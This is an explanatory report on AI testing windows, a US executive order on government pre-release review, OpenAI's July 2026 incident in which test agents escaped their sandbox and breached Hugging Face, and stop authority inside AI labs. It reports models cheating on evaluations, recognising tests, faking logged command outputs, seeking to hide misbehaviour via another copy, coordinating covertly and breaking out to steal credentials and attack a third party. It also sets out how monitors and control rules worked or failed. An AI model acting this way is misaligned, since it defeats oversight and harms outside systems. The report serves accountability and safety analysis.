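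Some abilities also take a long time to measure. METR (2026) noted in its June progress report that AI agents could complete programming tasks that would take people weeks. An agent works faster than a person, but evaluators have to run it many times and examine what it did. They also need tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) had written in February that models had nearly exhausted its existing tasks and that it would have to design longer ones.

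METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of that model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. Adding evaluators to run the same tasks would not have solved the problem, because the tasks needed to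 be better designed.

Testing is also difficult because developers keep changing a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. An early version is usually good enough for judging what a model can do, but it is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will still work after release, because that depends on the safeguards in the released version.

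Suppose one round of testing and repair takes ten days: four for testers to find and document a fault, four for the company to correct it, and two to get the new version running for the testers. A 30-day window then allows three rounds. The testers can check each repair in the next round, but if they find another fault in the third, the company will release the model with a repair that no outsider has checked. Doubling the number of testers may expose more faults in each round, but it won't add a round. A seven-day window closes before the first repair is ready.

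Automation helps if it shortens the round. If software finds in one day the faults that took people four days to find, the round falls to seven days and the 30-day window allows four rounds instead of three. Even if finding faults took no time, the other steps would still take six days, so the window would allow only five rounds.

### Automated and continuous testing

OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that testing times were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a company spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework presents automated evaluations as a way to keep up with more frequent releases.

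OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, provides some evidence that automated testing can find a weakness and confirm its repair without waiting for outside testers. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which would take one chip 80 years but ten thousand chips three days. The best attack found let the model solve 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks under the same attack.

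But the system card also contains the best evidence against relying on automation. Over several rounds of testing, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live readings from the company's detection software, so their success overstates how easily a criminal could do the same. It still shows that skilled people were needed despite a huge automated search.

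A second automated method replays real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations between GPT-5.5 and users who allow such use of their data, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply in each. Software then counted the replies that broke the rules. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To measure the error, it ran the same procedure with GPT-5.5 and compared the result with that model's actual replies. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

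A factor of 1.2 is good accuracy for common faults, but the errors were larger for rare kinds of violation, and the most dangerous failures may be so rare that they never appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecast it had published before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed the method too much. The factor of 1.2 therefore comes from reconstructing the past, which is easier than predicting how people will use a new model.

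Continuous testing is a better response to short testing windows because it starts earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they were about to release them. Without a launch date to meet, testers need not run out of time to investigate a difficult finding. Such an assessment also covers internal deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend, and required it to be complete before staff could use the model.

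If the worry is automated AI research, the right time to test a model is before staff get access to it, since it can speed up research as soon as they do. Starting early does not help with the final safeguards, which still need several rounds of attack and repair at the end.

### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

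METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, since that suggested the company would notice worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI accepted part of the point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

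A longer testing window can help if evaluators use it to build tests that are harder for the model to recognise, but repeating tests it already recognises does little good. During Apollo's preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.6 often generated remarks that it was probably in an evaluation. Apollo thought it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model without one, which it was free to do.

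### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the US government its own testing window. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had kept from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and companies wanted 14, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The government and the companies settled on a maximum of 30 days.

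Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but the government's access period can end weeks before then, because a company may give trusted partners the model first.

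The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers after consulting other officials. The director bases the decision on a classified test of how well a model can hack. The order would not cover a model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking. It also would not cover any use of a model inside the company that built it, which Amodei's later proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days addresses.

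The order has no rule for what happens when the 30 days run out. It neither requires the government to reach a conclusion by then nor allows it to extend the period. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval. On paper, then, the default favours release. A developer could even release a model without offering it to the government, whereas an American drug company must wait 30 days after applying before it can start a trial. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, praised the order for creating a test that could support compulsory review but criticised the administration for leaving the review voluntary.

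In practice the default has been less clear. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

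The Center is a critic of the administration, and a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). But OpenAI's conduct supports much of the Center's argument. The company had planned an open launch but waited 13 days because officials asked it to. No published rule limited how long that wait could last. A developer that fears export controls will probably wait until it hears from the government, so the lack of a decision holds the model back, although the order's text provides the opposite.

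The GPT-5.6 case came before the detailed framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the framework covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer who discovers a fault can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

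In September, a group called Protect Democracy criticised the secrecy around the framework, and federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose pre-release access to the American models most capable of hacking, whose safeguards it has repeatedly broken.

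## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on 41 of its servers, and copied some private data.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a testing window tied to a release date would not have covered it. The company depended on its own staff to notice problems and tell someone who could stop them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account of who knew what, and when. Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the breach, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

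### Three warnings

During training runs in May, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. The first note dates from 12 May, and by 26 May agents were also using the server to get onto the internet without permission. OpenAI wrote that "around the same time" an internal team observed an agent using the server as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say which team this was or whom, if anyone, the team told.

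Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run, and that European rules may not cover the unreleased model. OpenAI describes May more narrowly, saying that one team saw something. The first decision on record to let a run continue came a month later.

That decision followed an alert on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in real software. They found agents using the software server to exchange messages and to get into the network. But the staff on call to answer alerts advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before, and they kept control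 of it until 4 July.

OpenAI gave no reason for the advice. The most likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a scan that would alarm a bank's security staff looks normal during one. The responders had to judge whether the agents had gone beyond their task, which is harder than judging whether they were behaving like intruders.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt one running within about six hours of opening the incident. The rebuild cleared the message board, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

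OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders treated the episode as a software flaw, which the company fixed and reported to the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. A leader who knew about the message board would have had reason to ask why agents meant to work alone had been cooperating for weeks, and whether they would do so again.

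METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted jointly with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The first runs METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later.

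### How OpenAI learned of the breach

The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The decisive alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

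OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed in an earlier round of shutdowns.

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the last alert, but the company did not mention the three earlier warnings. In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day as the report, uses the stronger wording "should have".

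### Where the 54 days went

The table assigns the main intervals to the four parts of decision latency. The intervals overlap, so adding them up would count some days twice.

| Interval | Length | Part of decision latency |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents (12 May) to a team's observation (about 26 May) | 14 days | Noticing |
| The team's observation to the decisive alert (19 July) | 54 days | Passing the news on |
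| On-call advice not to stop (27 June) to the decisive alert | 22 days | Deliberation, which gave the wrong answer |
| Discovery of the server's compromise (5 July) to the restart (7 July) | 2 days | Deliberation without the full facts |
| Decisive alert to the first runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | Deliberation and carrying out |
| Decisive alert to the end of the model's training (25 July) | 6 days | Mostly carrying out |

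Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the May observation ever reached anyone who acted on it. The July alert had a separate cause, so the 54 days measure how long it took the agents to do something that a different detector caught and that staff then took seriously. Reading them as a slow escalation of the May observation would make the company look better than its account supports.

The on-call staff seem to have given their advice on the day of the alert, so they spent little of the 22 days deliberating. Their advice stood for the rest of that time, except during the pause after the outage. The breach began two weeks after they gave it, and a second opinion at OpenAI during those two weeks could have spared Hugging Face the breach.

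Faster decisions by the board's Safety and Security Committee would have changed little, because the committee could not have decided anything about a matter that OpenAI's own lead responders had not understood. OpenAI's account contains no sign that the committee heard about the message board in May or June. By 21 July, OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls.

Still, at least one warning reached senior executives. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed them months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the passages and argues that the management should go.

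Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI companies, but the evidence comes from the Times, whose reporters saw the messages. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response rests on workers who spoke anonymously. But a month earlier, in its summary of 26 August, OpenAI had acknowledged a similar gap. Before the breach, it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the breach. If the Times is right, the executives received this warning in time and chose speed, so better channels for bad news would not have changed their decision.

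### The afternoon of 19 July

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. By 14:43 the agents had stolen further credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00 the agents gained full control of a machine that was supposed to contain them, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved the problem the test had actually set, three minutes before the shutdown began.

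The administrator account remained in place until 00:55 the next morning. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 parts of the server that agents had used for messages.

The alert was about odd behaviour by some internal accounts, and staff connected it with the hacking test only later. Five and a half hours is not slow for a security team working out what such an ambiguous alert means, but agents can do a great deal in that time. METR found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main July message board within three hours of its first message. Before dawn on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon roughly 700 agents had joined the attack.

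### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI first announced its new rules in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also reported a two-week pause in some training. Automated detectors now monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of this system detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

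Those who answer the page may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers quickly, and it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

Giving responders this power beforehand is an example of predelegation, which lets a subordinate act under stated conditions without asking again. News no longer has to reach a leader before responders can act. The rule also reverses the default when people are uncertain. In June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule a run should stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false.

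If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and the page had gone out at once, the pause would have been due at 12:33, and the agents would not have had time to read the secrets or take over the machine. The case of 27 June is less clear. The responders knew the activity was real, so strictly they had no false alarm to declare. But they also thought it acceptable, and a tired engineer could easily record "expected behaviour in a hacking test" as a false positive. OpenAI is writing a severity scale to settle such questions beforehand, which may matter more than the rule's time limit. The triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

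There are other gaps. The first half-hour is a goal, and it begins only after the monitoring system detects a problem. OpenAI "expects" its staff to pause, which may hold up colleagues with a release date to meet. Frequent false alarms would interrupt legitimate research and could teach responders to dismiss alerts quickly. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. OpenAI requires it for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all tool use by the newer Astra models.

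The rule also barely covers restarting. The worst decision in this sequence was arguably to resume on 7 July, after responders had found a serious compromise and removed the part they understood. OpenAI has promised to clarify who can approve a restart but did not name the role in its report. Requiring agreement from someone who studies model behaviour would help, since the security staff had fixed the flaw they knew about and had no evident reason to wait.

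### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, in phrases such as "clearly infrastructure hacking", and METR found that they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. A monitor that read those passages should have had little difficulty recognising the hacking.

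But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied. It wrote that it had used hindsight from the investigation to make them better at finding the types of behaviour that occurred in July. Monitors tuned this way will do well on the July incident, but the next one may look different. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the alert would have stood out or arrived among dozens of others.

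Agents had regained internet access just over three days before the breach, so a page "more than a day" before it could also have come as late as two days after they regained access. The old monitoring had already alerted OpenAI earlier than that, on 27 June, 14 days before the breach, and again on 5 July, six days before. Both times people investigated promptly, and the tests continued or restarted. Another page in July would have helped only if the responders had then stopped the run, so the value of the new monitoring depends almost entirely on the pause rule that comes with it.

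METR's findings also raise a concern about later models. Some agents learned to make it look as though they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such false entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed was reading their records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs METR found in the transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record.

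### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood could say little about the human decisions behind the delay. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which had at first offered two days. The agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and how it investigated and responded. The sequence of human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI's own account, and METR did not see the company's report before publication.

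Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear whether the researchers knew this in May or worked it out afterwards. If they knew in May, the knowledge was more widespread than a single team's observation would suggest. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that it identified as the main coordinators of the attack. It suspects that an outside process killed them, but it does not know which one. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking anyone, so the breach may have shrunk by accident a day before Hugging Face ended it.

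METR disclosed several limits on its inquiry into the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed without the report saying so. There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. They also acknowledged weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These limits would be more severe in an inquiry into the managers.

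Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says OpenAI's report omits the instructions the agents received, the messages they exchanged, and all of the code. Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems in July. The complaint about messages is partly out of date, because OpenAI printed some of them in its summary the same day. METR also outlined the instructions.

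The omissions about people matter more for understanding the delay. OpenAI has not explained what the team that saw the message board in May did next, who received the on-call advice in June, or what the person who approved the July restart had been told. It wrote that it was still reviewing how its practices had shaped the response. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Some of the answers may therefore come out even if OpenAI does not publish them.

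## Who can stop a training run or a release inside an AI company

Since August 2026, the staff who answer OpenAI's most severe alerts can pause an experiment on their own authority. More senior people decide whether to halt a whole training programme or withhold a finished model from customers. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, a test, an internal deployment or a release. The leading developers set out who holds it in their safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies write the contents and can change them.

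### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessment. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair. Before a release, employees test the model and compile the results. The group judges whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

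The group cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice, because the framework lets leadership decide without it. This removes one source of delay, but it also means the company's own safety experts cannot hold up a release they consider dangerous. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can handle it on a fast track, but the framework sets no time limit for this.

The Safety and Security Committee is above OpenAI's chief executive and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the executives' decisions. In September 2024, the company gave the committee authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

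In October 2025, the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release became part of a settlement with Delaware and California. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed the two states' attorneys general not to oppose the change. Under the settlement, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee stays with the non-profit. Its chair does not sit on the corporation's board but may observe the board's meetings. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

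This is the strongest formal check at any of the three companies, because OpenAI cannot quietly abolish it. But the terms spell out a power only over releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and the board could presumably reverse a decision to train one, but the framework contains no procedure for doing so. It is also unclear whether the committee has ever halted a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025.

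One of the framework's rules applies during training. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that a new model, Astra, might be Critical in hacking, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The company therefore had to protect a Critical model before it had finished revising the policy for such models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how certain the company must be that its safeguards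 work.

### Anthropic's two officers, board and Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, relies on Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers.

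As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also explains, the board and the Trust must approve a report beforehand only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk. This is the argument that its model adds little to the dangers that other developers' models create anyway. The rule is good because a company could use that argument to excuse almost anything. However, the executives approve the report that contains the argument, so they have the first say on whether the argument played a major role, and so on whether the board votes.

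Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Neither power lets the Trust halt a training run or a release. To stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes, it would have to work through the directors it elects, who could overrule or dismiss him. That could take weeks, and a dismissal might be reversed, as the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive was in 2023.

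Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, which committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy requires it to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic must wait until it contains the risk as well as they do.

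These commitments may soon matter, because Anthropic said in November that it might be about to meet the threshold. But neither commitment would apply if several companies were close together and at least one of them were careless, which is the most likely situation. Anthropic would still be free to pause, and it promises in the policy to "strongly consider" doing so, but its executives would decide.

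### Google's unnamed decision-maker

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before a model with dangerous capabilities is released. The framework does not identify this function or its members. A separate responsibility report by Google (2026) names DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long, and the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reasonably calls it thin.

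Google also places the fewest requirements on training. If a model could help someone build a weapon, Google requires safeguards against misuse before an outside release, but not before internal use or further training. If a model could greatly accelerate AI research, Google requires safeguards before both outside release and "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating that research, but not before further training. Google normally requires protection against theft of the model before development continues, so a dangerous test result need not interrupt training if the model is already secure.

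### When nobody acts

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts, through the Risk Report | Not public |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | An unnamed "governance function"; the Launch Review forum for releases |
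| Who can overrule | Board | Board, under company law | Board of the parent company Alphabet, under company law |
| Board body with an express power to halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust, by refusing approval where marginal risk is decisive | None |
| Board body with an express power to halt a training run | Board, through its general power to reverse decisions | The same as for a release | None |
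| Default for a release | It waits | It waits | It waits |
| Default for a training run | It continues, unless the model is Critical and lacks safeguards | It continues | It continues if the model is secure |

All three companies hold back a release until someone approves it, but let training continue until someone objects. If they take an extra week to decide, the company loses a week of sales when the decision is about a release, but a model still in training can become more capable during that week.

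Companies often review internal deployments late or not at all. OpenAI's framework covers an agent that only employees use if it represents a substantial advance. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so it is doubtful that either document required a review beforehand.

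Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The next Risk Report, which may be months away, covers the decision to start using the model. Employees can use the model in the meantime. If research moves at twice its old pace, the 30 days alone are enough for what used to be two months of progress. Google's full assessment of dangerous capabilities is due before a model's first outside release, but the model may already have been helping researchers for a while by then.

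### The August pause at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI did more than shut down the research model on 25 July. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided which kinds of work could safely resume. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work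 on products continued.

OpenAI has not disclosed who ordered the pause or when. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as the announcement implies, it began by 4 August, at most 16 days after the decisive alert about the breach and at least three days before OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical. According to Forlini, the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development once a model became Critical. Executives therefore seem to have acted before this rule required them to, which is to their credit but makes the pause poor evidence that the rule works by itself.

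The pause ended after OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards in smaller runs and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would decide.

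### The stops of late September

By 30 September OpenAI had paused training again, this time of its latest models. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reported that the company was reviewing incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions while using US federal government websites. It is not public who decided on the pause, how long after the incidents they decided, or what work continued.

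OpenAI has not published a condition for ending this pause either, but it has proposed a rule that could serve as one. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The rule would reverse the default for training, since a run would have to wait until someone had made the case for it. But OpenAI described its guidelines as initial and was still writing the framework to put them into effect.

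On the same day, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

Jain gave the reason for the decision, but it is not public who made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate was responsible for it. It is also not public how long the decision took after the test results came in, or whether employees kept using the model, since shelving a release does not by itself end internal deployment. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model.

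OpenAI has since made it much quicker to carry out a stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction, and in July that took five and a half hours. Work also stops automatically, without a human decision, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

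### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues.

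Nobody can say how fast Anthropic decided on the delay, because there was no triggering event. Amodei announced it as chief executive, and company policy gives such decisions to him and the responsible scaling officer. It is not public whether the board or the Trust voted on it.

Anthropic's delay of the training run has an earliest end date, but the company has published no test it must pass before starting. In the same announcement, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, without setting a date. A condition like this is the better safeguard if someone other than the people waiting to resume judges whether the company has met it. A date alone gives staff a deadline, but it will arrive whether or not the safety work succeeds.

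### Cost and competition

OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that just the computing power for investigating the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A leading AI company can afford that, so its executives have more reason to worry about lost time, because a competitor that keeps training may release a better model first.

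Anthropic weakened its commitments in February, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must publicly admit that it is lowering them, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available.

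Companies have an obvious interest in arguing that a pause would let less cautious competitors get ahead, but others make this argument too. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a proposal from a research organisation, calls for far stricter limits than any company has adopted, but would still let a developer exceed its speed limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The argument is strongest against a long pause by a single company and much weaker against a pause of two or six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose such a short pause without waiting for the other to stop.

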